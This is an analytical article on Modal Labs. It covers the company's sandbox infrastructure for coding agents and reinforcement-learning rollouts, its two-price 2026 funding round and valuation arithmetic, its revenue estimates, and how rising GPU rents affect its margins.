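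Many agents are useless without some access, though. An agent that fixes bugs has to fetch the project and send back its changes. Huici advises keeping passwords in a separate program outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without a password, and the outside program adds one if the rules allow the request. Cursor sends all its sandboxes' internet traffic through a similar checkpoint, which enforces rules for each request and removes sensitive information. Modal lets customers restrict which internet addresses a sandbox can contact. But customers have to decide what access their agents need, and a careless customer can undo the safe default.

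### Saving work in progress

Modal first used snapshots to skip a program's startup. Sandboxes also need them to preserve work. After an hour, an agent may have edited 30 files and installed several libraries. Without a snapshot, that work is lost when the sandbox closes, and keeping the sandbox open while the user is away wastes money.

A filesystem snapshot saves everything on the sandbox's disk. It stores only the differences from the original image, so it is usually small. The customer can close the sandbox and later start another from the same point. A directory snapshot saves a single folder, which is useful for moving a project into a sandbox with newer tools. A memory snapshot also saves the running programs, so work can resume in the middle of a calculation. When Amplify wrote its account, Modal still treated memory snapshots as an early feature with limitations.

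Snapshots also let an agent try several approaches from the same point. Suppose an agent spends 40 steps finding a bug and sees two possible repairs of 20 steps each. Trying both from the beginning takes 120 steps, while a snapshot after the fortieth step reduces the total to 80 and lets the two repairs run at the same time.

### App builders

Modal says demand for its product took two years to surge. Amplify dates the first wave to the middle of 2025 and credits app builders such as Lovable, where a user describes a website or an app and an AI model writes it. Users expect to see the app working straight away, so the platform has to run a sandbox for each active user. A popular post can bring thousands of users within minutes, and most leave soon after.

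Liu and Frye built a demonstration app builder to show that Modal could handle such a surge. It created one app in about 30 seconds and 1,000 apps, each in its own sandbox, in about 300 seconds. For a single app, the AI model took about 90 percent of that time to write the code, and at larger scales the model's provider limited the speed. Modal's sandboxes therefore weren't the bottleneck at about three new apps a second, but the test didn't measure how much faster Modal could have started them.

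They also estimated that 1,000 sandboxes could support well over a million users a month. If each session lasts half an hour, 1,000 sandboxes can handle 2,000 sessions an hour, or 1.44 million in 30 days. But this assumes every sandbox is busy day and night. If average demand is a quarter of peak demand, the same limit of 1,000 allows only 360,000 sessions.

### Ramp's Inspect

The second wave came from background coding agents, which work on a company's existing software while its engineers do something else. Modal's best-documented example is Inspect, which the fintech company Ramp developed for its own staff. Three colleagues built the first version in two weeks, according to the software company Linear.

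An engineer, designer or product manager sends Inspect a request, for example through Slack. Inspect opens a Modal sandbox with Ramp's code and the databases and other services it needs to run. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and can open the product in a browser to take screenshots before and after the change. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that becomes part of the company's software once someone merges it.

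Setting up this environment from scratch would be slow, so Ramp does it every 30 minutes and saves a filesystem snapshot (Workman, 2026, *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal*). A new session starts from the latest snapshot and fetches only the changes since then, which lets the agent begin work within a few seconds.

Inspect's share of Ramp's merged pull requests rose quickly. InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026) reported about 30 percent for Ramp's main code repositories in January. Workman, who works for Modal, put the share at about half in February, and Modal gave 70 percent in its funding announcement in May. Ramp didn't require anyone to use Inspect, which suggests its engineers found it useful.

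The figures come from Ramp and Modal, and they count a one-line correction the same as a large new feature. Workman says both that Inspect "writes" these pull requests and that they are "started by" it, and the second wording would include changes that an engineer finished.

Ramp's engineers told InfoQ that the AI model was still the main limit on speed and quality. They also argued for building such an agent instead of buying one, because it could then connect to all of Ramp's internal systems. Modal benefits when companies build their own agents, whereas a company that buys Cursor's agents gets Cursor's own sandboxes with them.

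Background agents alone don't require huge numbers of sandboxes. Ramp, an enthusiastic customer, had hundreds of sessions running at once, while AI labs wanted far more.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the results and adjusting its weights to make successful behavior more likely. Programming suits it well because a computer can score the results by running tests.

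One complete attempt is called a rollout. In a typical coding rollout, the training system opens a sandbox containing a project with a known bug. The model reads and edits files, runs commands, and sees the output after each step. When it submits a repair, the system scores it using tests the model hasn't seen. Each attempt gets a fresh sandbox in systems such as *LEGO-RL* (2026), so files left over from one attempt can't affect another. The GPUs that update the model work separately.

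The model makes several attempts at the same task because the training system learns by comparing them. *CWM* (2025), a paper from Meta about a coding model, uses eight. In a simplified version of its method, a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one −1, and each attempt is then judged against the group's average:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is −0.5. The successful attempts have an advantage of 1.5 and the failed ones −0.5, so training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the two that succeeded. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Meta's researchers skipped such attempts, and later in training they concentrated on tasks that the model solved between 10 and 70 percent of the time. Even then, a lab pays for some sandboxes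 that provide no training signal.

Their collection had about 12,600 software tasks, and an attempt could take up to 128 steps. One pass through all of them would require:

12,600 tasks × 8 attempts = 100,800 sandboxes

100,800 sandboxes × 128 steps = about 12.9 million steps at most

These figures are only illustrative, because Meta's training run sampled some tasks more often than others and many attempts would have ended early. Steps increase the work each sandbox does, but not the number of sandboxes.

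The lab also wants the results quickly. At DeepSeek, the median container sandbox lasted 17 minutes. If each of the 100,800 attempts took that long, running them one after another would take more than three years, while running 10,000 at a time would take about three hours.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a test of 256 environments on one machine, where competition for the processor and disk kept the attempts from running fully in parallel. Large AI developers therefore spread the work across many machines. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes one such system. The table compares three developers' figures with Amplify's figure for a Modal customer.

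| User | Sandboxes at once | Platform | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | about 380,000 at peak, in one unit of about 160 machines | its own | Huang and colleagues |
| Cursor | hundreds of thousands per cluster | its own | *Composer 2 Technical Report* |
| Kuaishou | capacity for tens of thousands | its own | *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* |
| Unnamed major AI lab | about 100,000 | Modal | Amplify Partners |

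The three developers describe their own systems, but none has a reason to flatter Modal. Their numbers make Amplify's figure of 100,000 believable. DeepSeek's needs have since grown to millions of sandboxes at once for its V4.1 model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

This demand is also uneven. The DeepSeek unit in the table serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. If each lasted 17 minutes, an average of about 35,000 would be running at once, less than a tenth of the peak. Some last for hours, so the true average is higher, but the bursts are still large. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes. Such customers have the same reason as the song company to rent capacity by the second. DeepSeek rents extra cloud machines when its own are more than 80 percent busy.

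Another concern for Modal's investors is that all three developers named in the table built their own platforms, so the largest users don't necessarily need a supplier. Modal does have customers that train models, including Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Amplify also writes that Meta did the reinforcement learning for a recent open coding model "with Modal". If Amplify means CWM, the CWM paper only partly supports this. It names Modal, alongside Docker, as an example of a service that could run the containers, and says that an internal Meta service ran other code during training.

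### How much a faster sandbox is worth

Amplify argues that faster sandboxes improve the training itself. A model changes as it learns, so results from a slow rollout may come from an older version of the model and be less useful for improving the current one.

The best evidence on the size of the delays comes from employees of Daytona, a competitor that also sells sandboxes. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of system, from single containers to full cloud virtual machines, using the same fixed commands. Cold starts differed by up to 110 times on the simplest task. When the task included downloading a project and running its tests, the gap between the fastest and slowest systems fell to about 1.9 times.

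A rollout of 150 steps took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest, not counting the model's inference time. Graviet and colleagues calculate that the difference adds up to 5,316 hours of sandbox time over a million rollouts. At two cents an hour, that time costs about $110, and even at ten times the price it would cost only $1,100. But delays become expensive if they leave the training GPUs idle.

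*Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that has created millions of sandboxes for training, casts some doubt on how often that happens. Preparing sandboxes in advance shortened the wait for scoring but tied up more processor time, and the comparison runs didn't show that training went faster once under way. A lab still needs a supplier that can reliably provide tens of thousands of sandboxes, but it may have little reason to pay extra to save the last fraction of a second.

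### What Modal had disclosed by May 2026

Modal said in May 2026 that customers had launched over 1 billion sandboxes on its platform. At 3 million a day, the DeepSeek unit would need about eleven months to launch that many. The total includes sandboxes that ran for a second and others that ran for hours, so it is a poor guide to revenue. Modal said in the same announcement that Sandboxes brought in more than a third of its revenue.

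At the smallest size and the December list price, the 100,000 simultaneous sandboxes that Amplify cites for one lab would bring Modal roughly $2,070 an hour, or $18 million over a year if they ran day and night. Sandboxes that run large test suites would cost more, but a lab of this size could expect a discount and wouldn't train continuously. The lab could also move the work to its own machines, as DeepSeek and Cursor have done. At the time, though, it aimed to run 1 million sandboxes at once on Modal, which was already redesigning its scheduler to provide them.

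## February to May 2026: one round at two prices

On 11 February 2026, less than five months after Modal's Series B, TechCrunch reported that the company was in talks to raise money from venture capitalists at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. Bernhardsson denied that he was actively raising money and described his recent meetings with investors as general conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Modal Labs Targets $2.5 Billion Valuation for AI Inference Work*.

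TechCrunch's sources were well informed. Digital Today also summarized the report, naming General Catalyst as the likely lead investor and saying the talks were at an early stage. About nine weeks later, General Catalyst bought shares at that valuation. Bernhardsson's denial may still have been accurate at the time, since founders often meet investors well before agreeing to sell shares.

A valuation of $2.5 billion was more than twice Modal's September 2025 valuation but well below those of two rivals that also run AI models for customers. Fireworks AI had raised $250 million at a $4 billion valuation in October 2025. Baseten raised $300 million at $5 billion in January 2026, and Nvidia provided half of that money.

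Modal didn't announce the first sale of shares. By 13 May The Information was reporting a second set of talks, to raise $150 million to $250 million at a valuation of around $4.5 billion. Shopifreaks' *Modal in talks to raise at $4.5B valuation* (2026) summarizes the report and calls the price an 80 percent premium to a round "just a few months ago". That premium implies an earlier valuation of $2.5 billion, so people outside Modal evidently knew about the first sale.

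Modal announced the whole $355 million on 21 May at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It left the round's earlier valuation, $2.5 billion, out of the announcement but told Reuters about both. Seetharaman reported that the first investors bought at $2.5 billion, and that Modal sold a second tranche at $4.65 billion after other investors approached Bernhardsson.

General Catalyst explained its reasons for investing the same day, without mentioning a price. *Our Investment in Modal* (2026) argues that most competitors only run models, while Modal also handles training, large batch jobs and sandboxes. The firm expects a team that uses Modal for more than one of these to design the rest of its AI systems around Modal.

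### Who bought at which price

The most detailed record of the round comes from two marketplaces for shares in private companies. Forge's *Modal Labs stock* draws on Modal's certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out a US company's classes of shares. Nasdaq Private Market's *Modal Stock* gives the amount raised in each tranche. The amounts in the table come from Nasdaq Private Market, and everything else comes from Forge.

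| | First tranche (Series C) | Second tranche (Series C-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 |
| Price per share | $20.74 | $34.51 |
| Valuation | $2.5 billion | $4.65 billion |
| Amount raised | $205 million | $150 million |
| Main investors | Bain Capital Ventures, General Catalyst, Redpoint | the same three, Accel and Menlo Ventures |

The two amounts add up to the $355 million that Modal announced. Forge puts the second tranche at $175 million, which would make the total $380 million. A certificate sets the maximum number of shares a company may issue, so Forge's figure probably includes shares that Modal was allowed to sell but hadn't.

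The investors' names are less certain than the prices, because certificates don't normally identify buyers and Forge doesn't explain the source of its names. Seetharaman confirms that Accel and Menlo invested in the second tranche. General Catalyst must have bought in the first, because Shopifreaks already counted it among Modal's earlier backers on 13 May. Redpoint was then in talks to invest in the second, which suggests it bought at both prices. Only Forge places Bain in the first tranche. Modal said that all its major existing investors took part, but didn't say what each paid.

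Accounts also differ on which lead investor joined Modal's board. Seetharaman wrote that Redpoint and General Catalyst led the round, and her sentence most naturally reads as saying that General Catalyst would have a board seat. According to VibecodedThis' *Modal Labs Raises $355M at $4.65B Valuation* (2026), the seat went to Redpoint.

Redpoint probably already had a board seat. Redpoint (2025) credits its partner Patrick Chase with a large part in its Modal investment, and The Network Search's *Patrick Chase*, an online profile, lists him on Modal's board from 2023, the year Redpoint led the Series A. The new seat therefore most likely went to General Catalyst. This is uncertain because Nasdaq Private Market's board list in November 2026 included Chase but nobody from General Catalyst.

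### Before or after the cash

Modal described its $4.65 billion valuation as post-money. Seetharaman didn't specify which kind the $2.5 billion was. Forge labels it post-money as well, but its own share prices point to pre-money:

1. At $20.74 a share, a valuation of $2.5 billion corresponds to 120.5 million shares.
2. If Modal had that many before the first tranche, the 9.9 million shares it then sold brought the total to 130.4 million.
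3. At $34.51 a share, those 130.4 million shares were worth $4.5 billion, the figure in the May report of talks.
4. Adding the second tranche's $150 million gives $4.65 billion, the valuation Modal announced.

If Modal had 120.5 million shares after the first tranche instead, the same calculation would give $4.31 billion. The earlier share count also supports the pre-money reading. Investors paid $9.27 a share in the Series B at a valuation of about $1.1 billion, so Modal had between 117 and 119 million shares in September. It could easily have reached 120.5 million by April by setting aside new shares for employees, as startups regularly do. Under the post-money reading, Modal would have had only 110.7 million shares just before the first tranche, several million fewer than in September.

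The first investors therefore valued Modal at $2.5 billion before their investment and about $2.7 billion after it. The share price rose by 66 percent between the tranches. The increase from $2.5 billion to $4.65 billion is larger, at 86 percent, because only the second figure includes new cash.

### The average price

Modal titled its announcement "Raising $355M at a $4.65B valuation". The investors got more than the 7.6 percent of the company that those figures imply, because they invested most of the money at the lower price.

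The average price can be expressed as the single valuation at which the same money would have bought the same stake:

implied valuation = money invested ÷ fraction of the company received

Investors in the second tranche paid $150 million for about 4.3 million shares at $34.51 each, which brought the total number of shares after the round to 134.8 million. Investors in the two tranches together bought 14.2 million of these, or 10.56 percent.

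$355 million ÷ 0.1056 = about $3.4 billion

This estimate, about $25 a share, is 28 percent below the headline valuation. It assumes that Modal issued no other shares between the tranches, for example to enlarge its employee option pool. The exact size of the second tranche hardly affects the estimate, since Forge's figure of $175 million also gives $3.4 billion.

If the $2.5 billion were post-money, the first investors would have received 8.2 percent for their $205 million. The second tranche would have diluted that to 7.9 percent, and its investors would have received 3.2 percent, for a total of 11.2 percent and an implied valuation of about $3.2 billion. On the same assumption, a second tranche of $250 million, the most that the May report suggested, would raise the valuation to about $3.8 billion. Forge's share prices and counts make both scenarios unlikely.

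In hindsight, selling so many shares at the lower price cost Modal's existing owners money. The 9.9 million shares that Modal sold for $205 million in April would have brought in $341 million at the May price of $34.51. But Modal couldn't have known in April that anyone would pay that much, and it got the money a month sooner.

The average of two prices isn't necessarily a good estimate of a company's value. If a listed share trades at $20 in April and $34 in May, nobody in May would value it at about $25. The average is more informative if investors negotiate both prices as parts of one deal, because the higher price may then serve mainly to make the company look more valuable.

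### Other startups with two prices

By the time Modal announced its round, such deals had become common enough to draw critics. Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the Silicon Valley lawyer Louis Lehot, gives a typical example in which a lead investor buys shares at a valuation of $200 million, and other investors buy at $500 million three to eight weeks later. Lehot cites data from Carta, which makes software for tracking startup ownership, showing 20 such deals in six to twelve months. They became more frequent toward the end of 2025.

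Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* suggests that the practice is more widespread. Weston Moyer of the investment firm MVP Ventures estimated that a quarter of the deals he had recently seen had two valuations, and six other early-stage investors gave similar estimates. Carta's number is a count, while Moyer's is his impression of the deals he saw, so the true frequency is unclear.

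Newcomer also reported the most extreme of the well-known cases. Starcloud, which plans data centers in space, announced in March that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. It disclosed in its press release that the round had two tranches and that the venture firm Benchmark alone had led the first. It did not disclose that the first tranche, which closed only days before the second, valued the company at $250 million.

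The other two cases are Aaru, which uses AI to predict how people will behave, and Serval, which makes an AI help desk. Eqvista's *AI startups are selling the same equity at two different prices* describes the Aaru deal, and The Currency's *The fundraising tactic AI startups are using to juice valuations* reprints a Wall Street Journal report on Serval.

| Company | Prominent investor | Lower valuation | Higher valuation | Ratio | Time between |
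|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaru | Redpoint | $450 million | $1 billion | 2.2 | same round |
| Serval | Sequoia | about $400 million | over $1 billion | over 2.5 | days |
| Starcloud | Benchmark | $250 million | $1.1 billion | 4.4 | days |
| Modal | General Catalyst and Redpoint | $2.5 billion | $4.65 billion | 1.9 | a month |

The ratios compare published valuations, so new cash may inflate the other ratios as it does Modal's. Redpoint, which appears twice, made most of its Aaru investment at the lower price but could also invest more at the higher one.

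In such a deal, the lead investor gets cheap shares and a quick gain on paper. The startup gets a well-known backer, whose name attracts other investors, and a high valuation to show to job candidates and customers. The later investors pay more to get into a round that may already have more willing buyers than it needs. Defenders of the practice told Newcomer that a famous firm's money is worth more to a young company than anyone else's, so the firm can reasonably ask for a discount.

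Critics object mainly to how these rounds are publicized. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the AI-training company Mercor, called it "deceptive" for investors to buy in two tranches and then mention only the higher valuation. He was writing about Sequoia, whose partner Shaun Maguire replied that the practice was rare. Wesley Chan of FPV Ventures objected to the pricing itself, saying that "only airlines can get away with this".

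Lynch (2026), in *The Illusion of the $1B Unicorn*, explains that employees may receive options that they can exercise only at an inflated price, which reduces their eventual profit. A startup that can't live up to its headline valuation may also have to sell its next shares for less, which hurts morale and can trigger clauses that compensate earlier investors. Lynch writes for EquityZen, a marketplace for private shares, and recommends checking headline valuations against marketplace prices, so her employer benefits if readers distrust headline valuations. But an employee could easily be misled in the way she describes. At $34.51 a share, 10,000 Modal shares appear to be worth $345,000, but at the round's average price they come to about $250,000.

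A round can also have two share prices because some investors put in money before it began, in exchange for a promise of discounted shares. This may have happened in Modal's Series B, for which Forge lists $79 million at $9.27 a share and almost $8 million at $5.05.

### A discount for the leads or a rising price

Lehot considers a higher second price justified if something important changed between the two closings, such as a major new contract. A gap of a few days leaves little time for that. Modal's closings were 31 days apart, within the three to eight weeks he gives for an ordinary two-step deal, so the dates don't show whether the higher price was justified.

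Sacra estimates that Modal's annualized revenue rose from $160 million at the end of 2025 to $330 million in May 2026. If growth was steady over that period, revenue increased by roughly 17 percent between the two closings, which explains only about a quarter of the 66 percent rise in the share price. But General Catalyst may have settled on its price well before April, since the figure was already $2.5 billion in February. Between 11 February and the second closing, revenue would have grown by around 60 percent, almost as much as the share price.

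The most important unknown is therefore when General Catalyst and Modal agreed on the $20.74 price. If they agreed in February or March and spent several weeks on the paperwork, the second price is higher mostly because the business had grown. If they agreed in mid-April, the first investors probably got a discount, or the later ones were unusually eager.

Other evidence favors the view that the price rose between two separate deals. The second tranche supplied 42 percent of the money, which is too much for a token purchase meant to produce a headline. It included Accel and Menlo, which, as far as the records show, bought nothing at the lower price and so held no earlier shares that a higher valuation would make more valuable. Their purchases are therefore better evidence of what investors would pay for Modal in May than a second purchase by the original lead would have been. The $4.65 billion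 valuation was also in line with those at which investors had already bought into Fireworks and Baseten, so the $2.5 billion valuation looks unusually low.

The round also resembles a broader pattern among AI companies. *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months* (Garfinkle, 2025) described companies raising two or more large rounds in a single year. If Modal had announced April's sale at the time and called May's a Series D, it would have fit this pattern, and hardly anyone would have accused it of selling the same shares at two prices. Modal's announcement deserves some of the criticism because it applied the higher valuation to all $355 million. But Modal did disclose the lower valuation to Reuters that day, whereas Starcloud's press release had omitted its own lower valuation.

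The round is therefore better described as two successive deals, though a discount for the leads may have played some part. On that reading, $34.51 better indicates what a new investor would pay for a share in mid-May, while the $3.4 billion average measures how much of the company Modal gave up for the money. In October, other investors paid $106.14 a share.

### What comes with a $34.51 share

Even if $34.51 was a fair price for the shares sold in May, Modal as a whole may not have been worth $4.65 billion. Investors bought only 3.2 percent of the company at that price, and the headline valuation comes from applying the same price to the other 96.8 percent, the practice Gornall and Strebulaev criticized.

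According to Forge, every class of Modal's preferred shares has a liquidation preference equal to what investors paid for it, and all classes rank equally. The preferences are non-participating, so an investor who takes back the original investment gets nothing more.

Even on equal terms, the two tranches can receive different amounts per share, because the second tranche's preference is $34.51 a share and the first's is $20.74. The next table shows what each would receive if another company bought Modal. It assumes 134.8 million shares, counts employee options as shares, and excludes debts and fees.

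| Sale price | Second-tranche share | First-tranche share | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $44.52 | $44.52 | $44.52 |
| $3 billion | $34.51 | $21.85 | $21.85 |
| $2 billion | $34.51 | $20.74 | $13.65 |

In a $3 billion sale, the second-tranche investors would take back their $150 million, and the other 130.4 million shares would split the remaining $2.85 billion. In a $2 billion sale, the first-tranche investors would also do better by taking their money back. The preferences on all of Modal's preferred shares total about $466 million, so every investor would get back at least what they invested in any sale above that amount.

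This weakens one of Lynch's arguments. She writes that lead investors in two-price rounds have far greater protection against losses than those who pay more. In a sale of Modal for $2 billion, both groups would get back what they paid. The lower price gives the leads a larger profit if Modal does well, but it protects them better mainly if Modal goes public at a disappointing price. Preferred shares normally convert to common shares when a company goes public, which ends the preference. At a listing price of $25, the first tranche would have gained 21 percent and the second would have lost 28 percent.

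Some investors also negotiate protection against that. If the second tranche were guaranteed at least $34.51 a share in a listing and Modal listed at $25, Modal would have to give the tranche's holders about 1.4 common shares for each preferred share, diluting the other shareholders. Some of the unicorns that Gornall and Strebulaev studied had given such guarantees. In 24 percent of the unicorns, recent investors could veto a listing at a low price, so they could demand compensation for agreeing to one.

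Forge reports that each Modal preferred share converts into one common share, but not whether that ratio would change in a listing or whether anyone has a veto. Modal's classes rank equally, so none has seniority, the protection that Gornall and Strebulaev found most often. The headline valuation therefore probably overstates Modal's worth by less than the 48 percent average they found.

The difference matters most to employees who hold common shares or options to buy them. In the same study, headline valuations overstated the value of common shares by 56 percent on average. If the same were true of Modal, a common share would have been worth about $22 in May, close to what the first investors had paid for a preferred share in April. Since Modal's known terms are milder than many in the study, a common share was probably worth between $22 and $34.51.

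## May 2026: what the revenue and costs show

Investors who paid $34.51 a share in May were paying mostly for growth. Bernhardsson told Seetharaman that Modal's annualized revenue had grown from $60 million in September 2025 to about $300 million, a fivefold rise in eight months, or about 22 percent a month. Modal's valuation rose a little over fourfold in the same period, so it fell from 18 times annualized revenue to 15.5 times.

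The valuation looks much higher relative to past revenue. If Modal grew steadily between the figures it has disclosed, it took in roughly $115 million in the twelve months before the announcement, and the headline valuation was about 40 times that. That price makes sense only if the $300 million was likely to last and Modal kept a good part of it after paying suppliers.

### Conflicting revenue figures

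Modal took in about $100 in September 2022 and $30,000 in January 2023, Bernhardsson recalls in General Catalyst's *AI Infra Obsessed With the Developer Experience* (2026), an interview from September. A source told The Information that Modal was bringing in $3.3 million a month by March 2025.

After that, the published figures conflict. TechCrunch's February report, *AI inference startup Modal Labs in talks to raise at $2.5B valuation* (Temkin, 2026), cited sources who put annualized revenue at about $50 million, less than Modal later said it had in September. The research firm Sacra has published higher estimates.

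| Date | Annualized revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | nearly $40 million | a source of The Information |
| June 2025 | $90 million | estimate by Sacra |
| September 2025 | $60 million | Modal |
| End of 2025 | $160 million | estimate by Sacra |
| February 2026 | about $50 million | sources of Temkin |
| May 2026 | about $300 million | Modal |
| May 2026 | $330 million | estimate by Sacra |

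Temkin's sources were right about the valuation and about General Catalyst, but their revenue figure was probably out of date. Modal would have had to grow by about 70 percent a month to go from $50 million on 11 February to $300 million in May. The $50 million figure fits the middle of 2025 much better. It would also mean that General Catalyst was offering 50 times revenue. Steady growth between Modal's own two figures gives about $145 million for February, which makes the offer 17 times revenue, close to the multiples investors paid before and after. Alternatively, the sources may have left out customers who pay as they go, since Temkin labels the figure ARR, the stricter measure.

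Sacra's $90 million for June 2025 is also hard to believe, because revenue would have had to more than double in three months and then fall by a third over the summer. Modal's $60 million for September fits the March figure. Modal had a motive to pick a low starting point, since it makes the later growth look faster, but even if September's revenue had been $90 million, it would have more than tripled by May.

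Sacra's estimate of $160 million for the end of 2025 matters more, because it is the only one for the middle of the period. If it is right, Modal grew by nearly 40 percent a month in the last quarter of 2025 but by only 14 to 17 percent a month in 2026, so investors were buying into a company whose growth was already slowing. Without that estimate, Modal's figures fit accelerating growth just as well. Outsiders can't tell which is true, though the investors could presumably ask Modal for monthly accounts.

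### Revenue without a contract

Modal's revenue rises and falls with its customers' computing use, and Sacra says its pricing requires no long-term commitments. This helped revenue grow quickly. According to Bernhardsson, revenue jumped to $50,000 a month overnight in early 2023, when Modal's first major customer, Mage, moved most of its traffic to the platform. He slept badly and checked Mage's GPU use every hour.

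Usage-based revenue can fall as quickly as it rises. Suppose two companies each earn $1 million a month. One sells annual subscriptions, with renewals spread evenly over the year, and the other bills by the second. In January all their customers cut their use by 30 percent. The second company's revenue falls to $700,000 that month, and its annualized revenue drops from $12 million to $8.4 million. The subscription company loses revenue only on the twelfth of its contracts up for renewal that month, so it still earns $975,000. It has a year to find new customers before its revenue falls to $700,000.

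A customer can use Modal less even while its own business grows, by switching to a smaller model, rewriting its program so that each answer takes less GPU time, or buying its own machines. Modal's announcement names nine customers but doesn't include what any of them spends, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue Modal would lose if one left.

Fireworks shows how this risk can arise. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*, describe the coding company Cursor as a major customer on which Fireworks has depended. But in a late-May commentary, *The Inference Market Map*, Maheshwari writes that Cursor and Cognition are increasingly running their own inference. This could benefit Modal, because a company that stops buying inference from a supplier still needs GPUs to run its own models. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, says in Modal's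 announcement that Modal powers Cognition's production inference.

### Was coding "driving everything"?

Sandboxes brought in more than a third of Modal's revenue, or a little over $100 million a year at May's rate. Modal's annualized revenue grew by $240 million between September and May. If Sandboxes made up 35 to 40 percent of revenue in May, they could account for at most half of that growth, even if they had earned nothing in September. That is a smaller share than Shopifreaks implies by attributing the growth largely to them.

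Sandbox revenue also isn't the same as coding revenue. Applied Compute uses Modal's sandboxes for reinforcement learning, and DoorDash is building agents for merchants. Cognition's inference, by contrast, serves a coding product, but Modal would count that revenue outside Sandboxes. Coding's share of revenue could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

Bubna's emphasis differed from Bernhardsson's. In Latent Space's *Why AI Infrastructure must evolve for Agent Experience*, a podcast interview soon after the round, he says Modal's biggest use is inference that has to scale up and down. Modal first found customers among companies with their own audio, video, robotics and biology models, and stayed away from large language models. Bernhardsson told Seetharaman that Modal's customers included biotech companies, hedge funds and two weather-forecasting firms.

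The two founders could both be right, since the largest part of a business needn't be the fastest-growing. Bernhardsson may also have meant something broader than coding agents. Seetharaman's article links the rise in revenue to companies building more products with AI-written code. If AI lets a small firm finish its video app in a month instead of a year, the firm starts renting GPUs for the app eleven months sooner, so AI coding has increased demand for inference unrelated to code. In this sense coding might well have driven most of Modal's growth, but no revenue figure could confirm it.

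Modal would be a riskier investment if its demand came mainly from a few companies that make coding agents, because its revenue would depend on their success and on whether they bought their own machines. If demand came from thousands of firms that were building software faster, losing any one of them would matter much less.

### What a reseller keeps

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. For a company that rents GPUs and resells them, the main direct cost is rent, and it pays rent for idle GPUs too:

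gross margin = 1 − rent per GPU-hour ÷ (price per GPU-hour × share of rented hours billed)

Suppose a reseller charges customers $4 for a GPU-hour and pays $2 for it. For every 96 GPUs in use it keeps 24 idle as a buffer, so customers pay for 80 percent of the hours it rents. Each rented hour brings in $3.20 on average and costs $2, which leaves a gross margin of 38 percent. Then the rent rises 40 percent, to $2.80, while customers still pay $4.

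| Share of rented hours billed | Margin at $2.00 rent | Margin at $2.80 rent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | −17% |
| 80% | 38% | 13% |
| 90% | 44% | 22% |

The rent increase removes two-thirds of the margin at 80 percent utilization. Raising utilization to 90 percent, which Modal's scheduling and fast starts are meant to make possible, recovers less than half of the loss. To restore the full margin at 80 percent utilization, the reseller would have to raise its price by 40 percent too, to $5.60.

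### Rising rents

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports an increase of this size. The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI labs find GPUs, bases its index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks it against actual deals.

Many renters couldn't get GPUs at any price. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long contract, had sold out for every type of GPU. When its staff looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

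The shortage arose because demand for open models and agents grew faster than supply, AI labs renewed their contracts for old chips, and a jump in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed their orders. Most of the market had expected rents for older chips to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

Rents for the newest chips rose even faster. The hourly price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later on the Ornn Compute Price Index, according to venture investor Tomasz Tunguz. The index tracks short-term rentals, whose prices react more sharply than those of year-long contracts.

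Posted prices suggest a smaller change for older chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median hourly price for a group that includes the H100 at $1.35 in October 2024 and $1.60 in November 2026, while the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. But that group also includes cheaper chips, and SemiAnalysis warns that posted prices often change only after the contract market has moved. The contract figures are therefore the better guide for a company that rents in bulk.

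Modal's list price for an H100 has risen by only about 9 percent, from $3.95 an hour to $4.29. A reseller that paid October's contract rent, charged $3.95 and billed 80 percent of its hours would have had a gross margin of 46 percent. At March's rent and a price of $4.29, the margin would be 32 percent.

These aren't Modal's actual margins. Large customers may get discounts, which would lower the margin. Contracts Modal signed before the shortage would raise it, at least until they expired. Sandboxes mostly use CPUs, so their growth would make Modal less dependent on GPU rents.

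### From five suppliers to 13

Modal responded to the shortage by renting from more companies, including some that Bernhardsson had never heard of. It had 13 suppliers by the time of the round, and Latent Space counted 17 soon afterwards. Fireworks has eight, according to Sacra's *Fireworks Cloud GPU Dependency*.

Sacra's *Modal's hybrid procurement and margin advantage* argues that Modal can protect its margin by sending work to whichever cloud is cheapest. This works well when some clouds have spare capacity to fill. When nearly all of them are full, having more suppliers mainly helps Modal find enough GPUs to avoid turning customers away or slowing down their work. It doesn't make the GPUs cheap, and SiliconANGLE reported that Modal's infrastructure costs had spiked.

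The shortage also let providers demand longer commitments and more money in advance, according to SemiAnalysis. Most large GPU clouds prefer to rent out GPUs for at least a year, and ideally for two or three. Modal sells by the second, so if it rents GPUs for a year and its customers leave after three months, it still owes rent for the other nine. But a long contract saves Modal money if demand holds up and rents keep rising.

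### Margins at other companies

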